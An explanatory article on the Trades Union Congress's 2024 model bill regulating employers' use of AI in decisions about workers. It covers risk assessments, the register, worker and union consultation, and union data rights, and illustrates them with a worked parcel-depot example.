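# The Trades Union Congress's model AI bill: risk assessment, consultation and union access to data

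## What the bill is and which decisions it covers

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill is a draft law on how employers in Great Britain may use AI to make decisions about workers and jobseekers. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, commissioned the bill and published it on 18 April 2024. The bill would require employers to assess the risks in writing and consult staff and their representatives before using software to hire, rate, roster or dismiss people, or to help managers do so. Employers would also have to keep a register of these systems, and unions could ask for the data about their members used in AI decisions.

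Parliament has not enacted the bill, so it has no legal force. The law firm Linklaters noted in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* that the bill had no government backing when it appeared. In July 2026 the TUC, whose 47 member unions have 5.3 million members, was still asking ministers, in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), to legislate for the bill's provisions.

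The TUC's text is a detailed model bill that parliamentary drafters would still have to finish. It is laid out like a real bill, with 52 sections, four schedules and explanatory notes. But it has "xxx" in place of the presenting MP's name and "£xx" for several of the maximum awards, and the short title in section 52 does not quite match the title on the front. The TUC was a little generous when it called the text a "ready-to-go" legal blueprint in its launch press release, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*.

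### How the TUC came to write it

The TUC had been working on AI in employment for several years by then. Its main worry was algorithmic management, in which software does the work of a human manager. In 2021 it published a legal report by the barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, who found that existing equality, data protection and health and safety law offered useful protections but left gaps. According to the TUC's summary of these gaps in *The AI Bill project*, workers often could not find out how a system reached its result, had too little protection against discriminatory algorithms, and had little say over the technology or the data their employers collected.

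On 17 May 2023, before the TUC's model bill, Mick Whitley, then Labour MP for Birkenhead, introduced a private member's bill that drew on the TUC's 2021 manifesto, and told the Commons he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), the official record of the debate. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new bill. The Commons set the second reading for 24 November, but the parliamentary session ended in October and the bill went no further. Whitley's bill already included a duty to consult workers and a right to human review. It left the meaning of "high-risk" AI to guidance that a minister would write later, sector by sector, whereas the TUC's lawyers wrote a definition into their bill.

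The TUC launched its own drafting taskforce in September 2023. Its partners were the AI Law Consultancy, which is based at the barristers' chambers Cloisters, and Cambridge University's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. Allen and Masters drafted the bill. An advisory committee met on 21 September and 23 November 2023 and on 6 February 2024. Its members received the latest draft before each meeting, and the lawyers revised it afterwards. The TUC's Executive Committee approved the final draft on 5 March.

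The committee included techUK, the trade association for technology companies, and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, along with unions, academics and MPs from more than one party. The TUC states that the policy in the bill is its own and that nobody should attribute it to these organisations unless they have explicitly said so, so their membership is not evidence that employers support the bill.

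The TUC's evidence of public support is a YouGov online survey of 2,324 adults, carried out on 4 and 5 April 2024 and weighted to represent UK adults. YouGov put the workplace questions only to the 1,451 who were in full- or part-time work, and 69% of them thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing new technologies such as AI. This is decent evidence that workers like the principle of consultation, but weak evidence that they support the bill's particular duties, which are much more demanding than a general promise to consult. The bill would allow AI to make hiring and firing decisions, subject to conditions, whereas 77% of respondents opposed it making hiring decisions and 86% opposed it making firing decisions.

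### What counts as a decision made with AI

Most of the bill's duties depend on whether an employer is doing "high-risk decision-making", though the unions' right to data is wider. In the explanatory notes in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, Allen and Masters (2024) split that phrase into three conditions: there must be an AI system, it must take or support a decision about employees, workers or jobseekers, and the decision must be high-risk.

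The bill uses the definition of "artificial intelligence system" that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, updated in November 2023. Section 3 defines such a system as a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "infers" is meant to exclude software that only follows instructions, and the notes give the example of filtering data in an Excel spreadsheet.

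In practice the distinction is less clear. The OECD explains that the input can be human-written rules and code as well as data, so a system may qualify without learning from data. Allen and Masters also list as covered an absence-management system that monitors attendance records and automatically triggers each stage of a procedure. A programmer could build that with a counter and a few thresholds. It seems to differ from the spreadsheet in its consequences, since the notes exclude only processes that are "simply automated, routine, low impact and nothing more". An employer whose crude tool can lead to a warning therefore cannot count on the definition of AI to avoid the duties.

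Section 5 defines "decision-making" as any decision by an employer or its agent, including a decision not to act, that an AI system has "taken or supported". Because of the words "or supported", the bill covers a decision even if a manager signs off every recommendation. The notes give the example of a bank whose software ranks employees by performance. A human with authority to move people up or down the list then sets their bonuses, but the bank's use of the software is still covered. The bill sets no minimum for how much an AI system must support a decision.

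The bill covers only decisions about the workforce. A supermarket that uses AI to predict footfall and set shift times is covered, even if the system uses no data about individual staff. The bill does not cover a bottle factory that uses AI to decide how many bottles to make, provided the output does not affect anyone's shifts. Section 5 also excludes services that an employer offers to both staff and the public, so a lender's employee would have no claim under the bill if the lender's AI refused them an ordinary loan.

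### When a decision is high-risk

Under section 6, decision-making is high-risk if it has the "capacity or potential" to produce legal effects, or "other similarly significant effects", for a worker, employee or jobseeker. A legal effect is one that affects a person's rights and responsibilities under the common law, contract, tort (delict in Scotland) or the legislation in Schedule 1, which includes the main statutes on employment rights, equality, human rights, data protection, trade unions, working time, the minimum wage, and health and safety.

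This is already very broad. In their note on Schedule 1, Allen and Masters reason that any decision about staff made with an AI tool is high-risk if the tool has the potential to discriminate, because the Equality Act 2010 is on the list. Almost any tool for sorting people probably has that potential.

The bill does not define "similarly significant", a phrase its drafters adapted from the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, suggests in its guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, that organisations unsure whether an effect qualifies should consider its impact on matters such as a person's finances, health, and employment opportunities and circumstances.

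Schedule 2 is the more practical place for an employer to start. It lists decisions that are high-risk unless the employer can prove otherwise:

- recruitment, access to employment, and references
- wages and other terms, benefits, job evaluation, and working hours or times
- assessments of capability, performance, suitability, health, reliability, behaviour or attitude, and of union membership or activities
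- tracking of location or movements, including surveillance
- discipline and the termination of employment
- welfare, pensions, personal evaluations, and "other acts or omissions consequential to employment"

The final phrase could cover almost anything an employer does to its staff, so the list does little to narrow the bill. The list's main effect is to put the burden of proof on the employer, who would have to show that a rota or a rating was not high-risk if a worker challenged it.

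There is a fair case for that, since the employer chose the system and can question the supplier, while the worker usually sees only the result. But employers would have to justify leaving out even trivial tools. Section 6 allows the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, to make regulations on what an employer may rely on to rebut the presumption. The notes suggest these might cover routine decisions under significant human control, or processes the employer has agreed with a recognised union. Without such regulations, an employer would have to argue from the wording of section 6 alone.

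### Who is protected, and from when

The bill protects employees, workers and jobseekers. Employees have a contract of employment. "Worker" is wider and includes people who personally do work under other contracts, as many casual and platform workers do, but not people who run their own business and work for its clients or customers. A jobseeker is anyone actively looking for new employment, whether or not they have applied for a particular job. The notes give the example of a man who never sees an advert for nursing jobs because a recruiter's software predicted that only women would be interested.

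Besides setting duties for employers, the bill would give individuals the right to an explanation of a harmful high-risk decision and the right to have a human reconsider it. It would also strengthen protection from discrimination and, for employees, from unfair dismissal. Employees would have a right to disconnect outside working hours.

The bill does not automatically exempt small employers. Section 46 would let the Secretary of State remove or modify some duties for employers with fewer than 10 employees, including risk assessment, direct consultation and the register, but not collective consultation under section 39. The threshold counts employees, not workers, so as worded, a firm with nine employees and 60 casual workers could benefit from the exemption.

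The bill would come into force two years after Parliament passed it, to give employers, unions and regulators time to prepare. The Secretary of State could bring parts of it into force at other times.

### Three uses at a parcel depot

Suppose a parcel depot has 300 employees and 80 casual workers, and its managers plan to start using software on 1 October to score people's performance and allocate their shifts. In this example, the bill is fully in force, no later regulations change the position, and the casual workers count as "workers" because they do the work personally.

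The bill clearly covers the scoring tool. The tool uses scanner and attendance records to predict how quickly each person will clear parcels, then offers the busiest shifts to the people with the highest scores. It is an AI system making decisions about staff, and Schedule 2 lists both performance assessment and working times. A supervisor's approval of every rota would not change this, because the software would still have supported the decision. The managers could not plausibly prove that the effects are minor, because a casual worker who is not offered a shift loses a day's pay. The duties therefore apply, and the definition of high-risk decision-making covers the 80 casual workers as well as the 300 employees.

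A chatbot that drafts a dismissal letter is a harder case. It is plainly an AI system and dismissal is plainly high-risk, but it may not have supported the *decision*. If a manager has already heard the case, decided to dismiss and written down the reasons, and the chatbot only tidies the prose, it probably did not. The ICO takes a similar view of a comparable task under existing data protection law. In *What is ADM?*, it considers that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to have a legal or similarly significant effect.

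But suppose the manager pastes in the employee's disciplinary record and asks for a letter, and the chatbot supplies grounds for dismissal that the manager had not thought of. It has then arguably supported the decision, and if the manager asked whether to dismiss the employee, it certainly has. A worker's lawyer could also argue that a dismissal letter is one of the "steps in relation to the termination of employment" that Schedule 2 covers. The presumption does not settle this, because it concerns whether AI decision-making is high-risk, and the dispute is over whether any AI decision-making took place. A cautious depot would either treat the chatbot as covered or use it only to write up decisions that managers had already made and recorded.

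The canteen-ordering app falls outside the bill if it only takes orders and forecasts how many sandwiches to make, because, like the bottle factory's system, it makes no decision about workers. An app that recommends lunches based on each person's past orders is harder to exclude. Section 5 counts predictions about "personal preferences" as profiling, and therefore as decision-making, and Schedule 2 also lists the assessment of personal preferences. Read literally, these provisions would require the depot to prove that the app's recommendations are not high-risk. It should be able to do so easily, since nobody's pay, hours or legal rights depend on them. That would change if managers fed the order times into the scoring tool to find out who was taking long lunches.

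## Assessing the risks and keeping a register

Section 14 would forbid the parcel depot to use its scoring software for high-risk decision-making until it had carried out a Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA). Section 15 would require the managers to share the assessment with staff and take account of their concerns at least a month before the software is first used, so they would have to finish the assessment in August to start on 1 October as planned.

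### The first assessment

The first WAIRA must contain twelve items "unless not reasonably practicable". The table below groups them and gives invented examples of what the depot might write. A real assessment would be longer.

| What section 14 requires | The depot's entry |
|---|---|
| The system, its value chain and its start date | Shift-scoring software from an outside supplier, which trained it on scanner records from other depots. The supplier has not told managers which depots or years. An IT contractor links the software to the scanners and the rota. First use: 1 October. |
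| The kinds of decision, and the purpose | Scoring performance and offering shifts. The aim is to clear each night's parcels before the vans leave. |
| The logic, the data, and how personal data will influence decisions | The software predicts each person's parcels per hour from 12 weeks of scanner and attendance records. The highest scorers get first offer of the busiest shifts. Any absence lowers a score, whatever the reason. |
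| How the employer will monitor accuracy | Managers compare predicted and actual parcels per hour each month. A prediction within 10% counts as accurate. |
| The risks to rights under five named laws, and how the employer will monitor them | Equality: absence linked to disability or pregnancy lowers scores. Safety: people may skip breaks or lift badly to keep up. Privacy and data protection: constant tracking, and shared scanners that credit work to the wrong person. Managers compare shift offers by age, sex and disability each month and check injury reports. |
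| Measures to remove the risks | Leave absence linked to disability or pregnancy out of the score. Stop rewarding speed above a safe pace. Give each person a scanner login and let staff correct their records. |

The entry about absence is probably the most useful one. Managers would have to explain how personal data will influence decisions, and to do so they would have to find out that the software treats a hospital appointment the same as sleeping in. Writing that down would make both the discrimination risk and the remedy fairly obvious.

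Section 4 defines the value chain as the tools, services, code, components and processes that go into a system before an employer deploys it, from acquiring the training data to configuring the finished application. This chain is harder to assess because the depot's managers have first-hand knowledge of only the last few steps.

The accuracy entry is weaker than it looks. Section 14 leaves the employer to define the metric, and the depot picked 10%. People with low scores also seldom get busy shifts, so managers have little chance to discover that the software misjudged how they would cope. Offering a few busy shifts at random would help, but section 14 does not require such a test.

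The five laws are the UK GDPR, the Data Protection Act 2018, the Equality Act 2010, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Schedule 1, which helps to determine whether a decision is high-risk, lists more laws, including trade union law. If the software marked people down for time spent on union duties, the threat to their rights under trade union law would help to make the decision high-risk, but the depot would not have to assess that threat in its WAIRA. The threat might still come up under human rights or data protection, but the omission is odd in a bill that a union federation commissioned.

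### What each annual repeat adds

The depot would have to repeat the assessment at least every 12 months for as long as it used the software. From the second WAIRA onwards it would have results to report as well as plans. Section 14 requires it to add:

- the effects on people with protected characteristics under the Equality Act, such as age, race, sex and disability, including how far the system made inaccurate decisions
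- how often human reconsideration under section 18 changed a decision
- any incidents in which the decision-making caused harm in the workplace

In their explanatory notes, Allen and Masters give the example of a warehouse system that raises an alert when it detects someone working unsafely. After 12 months a manager checks 10% of the alerts against CCTV, records the percentage that were wrong, and looks at whether false alarms affect some groups more often than others. They consider this consistent with section 14.

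This check is workable and takes little time, but it only catches false alarms. Nobody watches footage of the people the system did not flag, so the check cannot find dangerous behaviour that the system missed. The sample may also be too small to compare groups. If the system raised 400 alerts in a year, the manager would check 40, and only about four of those might concern a group that makes up a tenth of the workforce.

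The number of changed decisions also means very little without the number of review requests, which Section 14 does not expressly require the employer to record. Suppose human reviewers changed nine of the depot's shift decisions in a year. If ten people had asked for a review, the software would be performing badly. If 900 had asked, either the software would be performing well or the reviewers would be approving its decisions without proper scrutiny.

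To measure effects on protected groups, the depot also needs to know who belongs to them. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* explains that race, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special category" data, which an employer may use only if it meets an extra legal condition. The words "unless not reasonably practicable" apply to the twelve basic items but not to these annual additions. A depot that had never asked its casual workers about disability would therefore have to start asking, and some would understandably decline to answer.

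The bill is vague about software that changes between assessments. The notes describe a task-allocation tool that the employer later updates to log keystrokes and social media use, and state only that the employer must review it before implementation and at least annually. That may or may not require a new review before the update. Section 14 leaves the treatment of modifications, and the form of the WAIRA, to guidance from the Secretary of State, which may differ by size of employer. Without that guidance, a supplier could add keystroke logging in November and the employer might argue that it could wait until its next annual review, the following August, to assess the change. It would also be unclear whether a WAIRA should be a two-page form or a long technical report.

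### How a WAIRA differs from a data protection impact assessment

The depot already has to do something similar. The UK GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The scoring software clearly meets that test, for several reasons. The ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?* says that combining innovative technology, such as AI, with scoring is enough to require one. Employees may also count as vulnerable, because the imbalance of power makes it hard for them to refuse. The ICO's guidance on monitoring gives performance management that may cause financial loss as an example of high-risk processing.

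The table compares the two assessments. The DPIA column follows the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* and its guidance on when to consult the ICO. The ICO has marked *How do we do a DPIA?* as under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

| | DPIA | WAIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk | AI that takes or supports a high-risk decision about staff or jobseekers |
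| Risks | Physical, emotional or material harm, including discrimination and financial loss | Risks to rights under the five named laws |
| Is the system necessary? | The employer should consider other reasonable ways to get the same result | Section 14 has no separate test |
| Consulting workers | The employer should seek their views unless it has a good reason not to | The employer must discuss the assessment with them |
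| Who sees it | Publication is good practice | Employees and workers, and regulators on request |
| Repeats | Under review, with a possible repeat after a substantial change | At least every 12 months |
| If a high risk remains | The employer must consult the ICO before it starts | No equivalent |

The depot would need both assessments, but some employers would need only one. The supermarket that sets shift times from footfall, without using data about individual staff, would need a WAIRA but not a DPIA. The ICO gives the example of a sales firm that wants to track the location of its employees' company cars. The firm needs a DPIA whether or not it uses AI, but it would need a WAIRA only if an AI system made or supported decisions about the drivers.

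A proper DPIA already goes well beyond privacy, so the WAIRA adds less to the assessment of risks than one might expect. It adds the supply chain, a stated measure of accuracy and the yearly results. But an employer could fill in all twelve items of the WAIRA without separately considering whether it needed the software at all, a question that a DPIA includes.

The two differ most on consultation. An employer doing a DPIA can decide not to consult workers if, for example, consultation would be disproportionate or compromise commercial confidentiality, provided it records why. Section 15 contains no such exception. The ICO's *Monitoring workers guidance summary of responses* reports that one respondent to its consultation argued that transparency and a DPIA should be enough, without consulting workers.

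### The register

Section 16 would require the depot to keep a register of the AI systems it uses in high-risk decision-making, so far as this is reasonably practicable. For each system the register must give:

- its identity
- the dates on which use began and ended
- the categories of high-risk decision it took or contributed to
- its purpose
- the types of data it processes
- the existence and date of any WAIRA

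The depot's register entry would be short. It would record that the depot has used shift-scoring software since 1 October for performance scores and shift offers, with the aim of clearing parcels before the vans leave. It would also list the scanner and attendance data the software uses and give the date of the WAIRA, which is August.

Workers, employees and jobseekers must be able to read the register in a readily accessible format. This is especially important for jobseekers, because section 15 requires the employer to share the WAIRA only with its employees and workers. Someone applying to the depot could learn from the register that a WAIRA exists, but would have no right under these sections to read it. The register need not include error rates, the risks the employer found or the name of the supplier.

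The employer has three months from the day of first use to make the entry, and another three months to record any later change. The depot would therefore have until about 1 January. A casual worker who joined in November for the Christmas rush could work the whole season and leave before the software appeared on the register. The permanent staff would have seen the WAIRA over the summer, so the delay mostly hurts newcomers and applicants, who have the fewest other ways of finding out. The entry is so short that an employer that has already completed a WAIRA could probably make it on the first day.

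### What regulators could see

Section 41 would let regulators request WAIRAs and registers. Schedule 3 identifies the regulators only by referring to a list in a 2007 order, so a manager would have to look up the order to find out who could make a request.

Under Schedule 4, the regulator sends a notice requiring information or documents. If the employer fails to comply without a reasonable excuse, or seems likely to, the regulator can ask the county court, or the sheriff in Scotland, for an order. Ignoring the notice or the order without a reasonable excuse and falsifying the documents are criminal offences, punishable by a fine of up to level 5, the top of the standard scale. The employer does not have to hand over anything that other legislation forbids it to disclose, and there are exceptions to protect the intelligence services.

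This power covers only information that employers produce under sections 14 and 16, so a regulator could not use it to obtain the supplier's technical files or inspect the software. Employers do not have to send their assessments to anyone, and section 41 does not oblige regulators to ask for them. If the depot had never done a WAIRA, it would have nothing to hand over, and a worker or jobseeker would have to take the breach to an employment tribunal. If a regulator read the WAIRA and thought the software dangerous, it would have to rely on any other powers it had.

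### Starting despite a serious risk

Section 14 forbids an employer to use the software without an assessment, but it sets no level of risk at which use must stop. The employer has to list the measures it will take "with a view to eliminating the risks", but those measures don't have to succeed. Read literally, section 14 would let the depot record that its software is likely to discriminate against disabled staff, list an hour's training for supervisors as the remedy, and go ahead once it had consulted.

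The depot would be foolish to do this, because the Equality Act would still apply and a disabled worker's lawyer could use the employer's own record of the risk as evidence. But the threat of a claim mostly works after someone has lost shifts, and it gives employers a reason to write bland assessments.

Data protection law does bar an employer from starting to process data until it has consulted the ICO, if a DPIA identifies a high risk that the employer cannot reduce. The ICO gives its advice within eight weeks, or up to 14 in complex cases. It can issue a warning or, if it has more serious concerns, limit or ban the processing. This rule would still apply to the depot under the bill, but it would not cover the supermarket's system because that system uses no personal data.

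Adding a similar rule to section 14 would close that gap. A regulator would need staff to deal with the referrals, and some employers would rate every risk just below the threshold. Even so, a bill that treats these decisions as high-risk should specify what happens when the risk stays high.

### When the supplier will not explain the system

The supplier's silence in the depot's specimen is realistic. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026) reports that when the ICO audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools, it found that providers had repeatedly tried to pass their legal obligations on to clients, often through vague or incomplete contracts. They did this by classifying themselves as "processors", which handle personal data on a client's instructions, rather than "controllers", which decide how and why to use it. The ICO considers a provider likely to be a controller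 if it develops a central model for many clients.

The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* covers consensual audits of tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. The audits led to 296 recommendations, and data protection impact assessments and risk management were the second most common subject, according to *Recruiting the right AI* by the law firm Doyle Clayton. Providers accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

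Under section 14, the depot could argue that it was not reasonably practicable to describe the value chain or the logic because the supplier would not disclose them. On the most natural reading, the section would excuse only the missing descriptions, and the depot would still have to assess the risks as best it could. For instance, it could run last year's records through the software and compare the scores of different groups without access to the code.

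It is unclear how far employers could rely on the excuse in section 14 that something is not reasonably practicable. According to the notes on section 17, which gives people a right to an explanation, an employer cannot reasonably examine a system that analysed more than a million users to find out why one man never saw a nursing advert. If a tribunal applied section 14 as leniently, employers could leave the most informative entries blank. The bill lets the Secretary of State define what is reasonably practicable for the register, explanations and human reconsideration, but not for section 14, so tribunals would probably have to decide case by case.

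But the employer has to prove that it complied. A depot that signed the contract without asking how the software worked should find it hard to persuade a tribunal that disclosure was impracticable. It would have a better case if it had asked in writing and tried other suppliers, and they had all refused too.

The bill is inconsistent about opaque software. Allen and Masters describe an employer that buys a system for assigning people to teams, audits it before use and reviews its effects on protected groups every year. A woman complains that she is repeatedly assigned to inferior projects because of her sex, and the employer cannot explain why this happens. Its defence to her discrimination claim would succeed. Elsewhere in the notes, they suggest that a tribunal could recommend that an employer stop using a system if the employer cannot explain the main parameters. An employer could therefore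 have a defence to discrimination while using a system that it might have to give up because of a different breach.

Since section 14 puts no duty on the supplier, the depot's best chance to get answers is before it buys. The ICO's *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment* (2024) advises employers to question providers and seek clear assurances before procurement, starting with whether they have completed a DPIA. The depot could also write the twelve items into the contract. A large retailer could probably get the supplier to agree to this, but a single depot might not be able to.

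### Whether this duplicates existing paperwork

An employer could fairly object that it already does this work. The depot has health and safety risk assessments and should have a DPIA, and those documents would contain much of what it would put in a WAIRA about the system, the data, the risks and the remedies.

In answer, the notes say that many employers already carry out risk assessments for purposes such as health and safety or equality auditing, and that the WAIRA extends their scope. That is reasonable, but it does not address the overlap with the DPIA. The bill has no provision for counting a DPIA towards a WAIRA, though it does not stop an employer from writing one document that satisfies both sets of rules. The guidance on form could include a combined template, which would meet most of the objection with little effort.

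Recent evidence also suggests that employers do the existing paperwork badly. For *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about their use of automated tools in hiring. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that some had not completed a full DPIA before they began processing personal information, and that many of the DPIAs the regulator reviewed did not meet all the legal minimum requirements. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair or produced biased outcomes, though a few carried out regular bias reviews. The law firm DLA Piper, in *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), reads the report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

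The ICO gives no figures for how many DPIAs were missing or deficient. It looked only at recruitment, so the findings may not apply to rotas and performance scores. This was not an audit, and the employers took part voluntarily. Firms that volunteer to talk to their regulator are probably more careful than average, so practice among employers generally may well be worse.

These findings weaken the claim that existing assessments are sufficient, but an employer that cannot manage a DPIA may not write a good WAIRA either. The main reason to expect a WAIRA to work better is that more people would read it. An employer can skip a DPIA without its staff noticing, whereas the depot's 380 employees and casual workers would have a right to see the WAIRA before the software started scoring them.

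## Consulting workers and unions, and giving unions data

The depot would have to consult twice before it used the scoring software. Section 15 requires direct consultation with the workers and employees whom the software may affect. Section 39 requires collective consultation with representatives of the affected employees. It would add this duty to the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* (the 1992 Act) as new sections 198C and 198D. The 1992 Act already contains the rules on consulting about redundancies. Section 38 would also give unions a right to data about their members.

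### The two consultations side by side

| | Direct consultation | Collective consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Affected workers and employees | Representatives of affected employees |
| Timing | Complete at least one month before first use | Begin in good time, and at least one month before first use |
| What the employer must do | Share the WAIRA, listen to concerns, and discuss how to remove or change anything adverse | Consult on the risks, the planned remedies and employees' concerns, with a view to reaching agreement |
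| Written information | The WAIRA | The same twelve items as a first WAIRA, and a copy of the register |
| Repeats | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Section 15 leaves the method of direct consultation to guidance from the Secretary of State, which may vary with the type of work and the level of risk. Without guidance, the depot could probably email the WAIRA to all 380 people, discuss it at a meeting on each shift and write down what workers said. Managers would not have to answer suggestions in writing or give reasons for rejecting them, but they would still need good notes in case anyone made a claim.

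Staff can raise concerns beyond their legal rights, because both sections also cover effects on well-being and any loss of "human connection" with the employer. For example, a worker at the depot could object that the employer now uses a score to set her shifts, when a supervisor who knew about her childcare used to arrange them.

Neither consultation gives staff a veto. Managers have to try to reach agreement with the representatives, and a tribunal might find a breach if the managers had clearly decided beforehand. If the talks fail, managers can still start using the software on 1 October.

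The employer has to consult the 80 casual workers only directly, not through representatives, although the software allocates their shifts too. It has to give representatives a written assessment of the risks to employees, workers and jobseekers, but the duty to consult about risks mentions only employees' rights. A union could still raise the casual workers' problems, and a sensible manager would discuss them.

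Jobseekers get neither form of consultation. An employer that used AI only to rank outside applicants could argue that it had nobody to consult, since the tool did not affect its current staff.

### Who represents the employees

Suppose the depot recognises an independent union for 280 of its 300 employees, but not for its 20 supervisors, whom the software will also score. The depot must consult the union's representatives about the 280. This duty depends on which jobs the recognition covers, so the representatives speak for everyone in those jobs, including non-members.

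For the supervisors, the depot can consult representatives they elected or appointed for another purpose, such as a staff council, if those representatives have authority to be consulted about the software. Or it can hold a new election. The depot decides how many representatives will be elected and how long they serve, but all affected employees can vote, and the ballot must be secret so far as is reasonably practicable. Both kinds of representative, like those from the union, must have access to the affected employees and suitable facilities, such as a room to meet in.

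An employer that invites staff in good time to hold an election does not break the rules if the election runs late, provided it consults as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards. If the supervisors elect nobody within a reasonable time, the depot must give the information to each of them.

The duty has no minimum number of employees, which makes it rather silly for very small employers. A café with three employees that used AI to set its rota would have to invite them to elect a representative, then consult both the representative and all three employees directly. Extending the small-employer exemption to section 39 would be a simple improvement.

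### How this compares with redundancy consultation

The TUC says in its background paper that the new duty "mirrors" section 188 of the 1992 Act, on collective redundancies. Allen and Masters name section 188A as the model in their notes, but the duty to consult is in section 188, and section 188A only sets the rules for electing representatives.

The bill's duty to consult and the existing duty to consult on collective redundancies both require an employer to consult a recognised union or other representatives with a view to reaching agreement. According to the UK government's *Collective Redundancy*, the redundancy duty applies when an employer proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. The bill has no such threshold, and its minimum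 period is one month however many people the software affects.

Redundancy consultation also happens only occasionally. About 3,900 employers in Great Britain notified the government that they were starting a collective redundancy process in the year to November 2025. The bill's duty would apply every year to every employer that used AI to set a rota or rate its staff, which is probably a far larger number. "Mirrors" fairly describes the procedure but understates how much more consulting there would be.

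The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum award for failing to consult on redundancies from 90 to 180 days' pay for each affected employee. The UK government's *Your Redundancy Protections* gives 6 April 2026 as the date of the change. If the depot made 100 people redundant without consulting, and each earned £700 a week, it could owe up to £18,000 per person, or £1.8 million in all. An employer that fails to notify the government of the redundancies may also be committing a criminal offence. The bill contains no duty to notify the government, and its maximum award for failing to consult representatives is "£xx".

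The 2025 Act will also add a second threshold that counts redundancies across a whole organisation. In a consultation that closed on 21 May 2026, ministers proposed setting it between 250 and 1,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom proposed changes to collective redundancy threshold* (2026). The law firm expected the change to take effect in 2027.

Even an established duty does not guarantee that employers consult. Tribunals received 5,026 cases in 2022/23 about failures to inform and consult on redundancies. That figure counts all cases received, whether or not they succeeded, but it suggests that a new duty with a small penalty would achieve little by itself.

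### The union's right to data

The TUC first proposed a right to data in 2021, because employers could analyse the information they collected about staff and unions had no comparable power. Under section 38 of the bill, a union could request all the data that an employer collects about the union's members and uses, or proposes to use, in AI decision-making. The union must specify the type of data and the period it covers, which can start no more than 52 weeks before the request. The employer then has two months to provide the data in an accessible form, so far as is reasonably practicable. It must anonymise the data unless the members expressly agree otherwise in writing, and any member can object in writing and be left out.

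The right also covers decisions that are not high-risk. If the canteen app's recommendations count as profiling, the union could ask for its members' lunch orders, even if the depot had proved that the recommendations were not high-risk.

On its face, the right is not limited to recognised unions either. Section 38 gives it to "a trade union", as defined in the 1992 Act. A union that the depot had never dealt with could therefore make a request if it had members there. There is a good case for this, because staff without a recognised union have fewer ways to find out what their employer is doing. But several unions could each make requests as often as they liked. An employer can refuse a worker's vexatious or excessive request for an explanation or a human review, but section 38 has no such exception.

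The union might still be unable to answer its main questions with this data. To find out whether the software gave union members worse shifts, the union would need to compare them with non-members, whose data it has no right to see. It is also unclear whether the software's scores count as data "collected by an employer". If they do not, the union would receive the scanner and attendance records but not the scores.

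#### Knowing who is a member

Section 38 does not explain how an employer would know whose data to provide. The depot would know some of the members if it deducted their union subscriptions from their pay. Otherwise the union would have to hand over a list of names, and people who had kept their membership private might reasonably be alarmed. The right to object makes this worse, since a member who writes to the employer to opt out reveals that they belong to the union.

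Under the bill, the Secretary of State must make regulations on how unions request data and how people object. The regulations could let all staff object in advance, whether or not they belong to a union. Alternatively, they could have the union send its membership list to an independent person, who would pick out the members' records and anonymise them before the union saw them.

#### Anonymising small groups

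The depot could not anonymise the data just by deleting names. Suppose five union members work on Sunday nights and the depot provides their scanner records with the times left in. Anyone who remembers who was off sick on a particular Sunday could work out which record belonged to that person. Under section 7 of the bill, a person is identifiable if someone can identify them indirectly, including from location data.

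The depot could instead provide an average for the five, which would protect their privacy but hide the one person whose score had fallen sharply. Written consent does not fully solve the problem, because if four of the five agree to be named, anyone can work out that the unnamed record belongs to the fifth.

Averages would work much better for a large group. If the union had 150 members at the depot, managers could compare men with women, or day shifts with night shifts, without identifying anyone. For a group of five, the depot might argue that it was not reasonably practicable to provide anonymised data at all, though it would have to prove this to a tribunal.

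The depot could probably solve this most neatly by giving the union properly anonymised figures for everyone the software scores. Section 38 does not require this, but managers would not need to know who was in the union, and the groups would be bigger. The union could also compare its members with other staff if the independent person marked which records belonged to members.

### The depot's calendar

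The table puts these duties in order, assuming that the union asks for data on 1 November.

| Date | What the depot must have done |
|---|---|
| August | Completed the WAIRA and shared it with staff |
| 1 September | Finished direct consultation and begun collective consultation |
| 1 October | First day of use |
| 1 January | Answered the union's request for data and, at about the same time, added the software to the register |
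| The following August | Completed the second WAIRA |
| The following 1 September | Repeated both consultations |

The bill does not state whether the 12 months between consultations run from the last consultation or from the first day of use. The table uses the earlier and safer date.

The order of the two consultations is awkward because the depot's deadline for finishing talks with individual staff is also its deadline for starting talks with their representatives. If the union persuaded managers in September to leave all absences out of the score, staff would have discussed an outdated version of the software, and the bill does not require the depot to consult them again. Running both consultations together from July would be better, but the depot would have to finish the WAIRA earlier.

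The union would also struggle to get data in time. Because section 38 covers data that an employer "proposed" to use, the union could make its request before 1 October. But to be sure of an answer by 1 September, it would have to ask by 1 July, when it might not know the software existed. A request on 1 November would produce data for the following year's consultation. Shortening the deadline to two weeks for a proposed system, or requiring the employer to provide a sample with the WAIRA, would make the right much more useful while the union could still change something.

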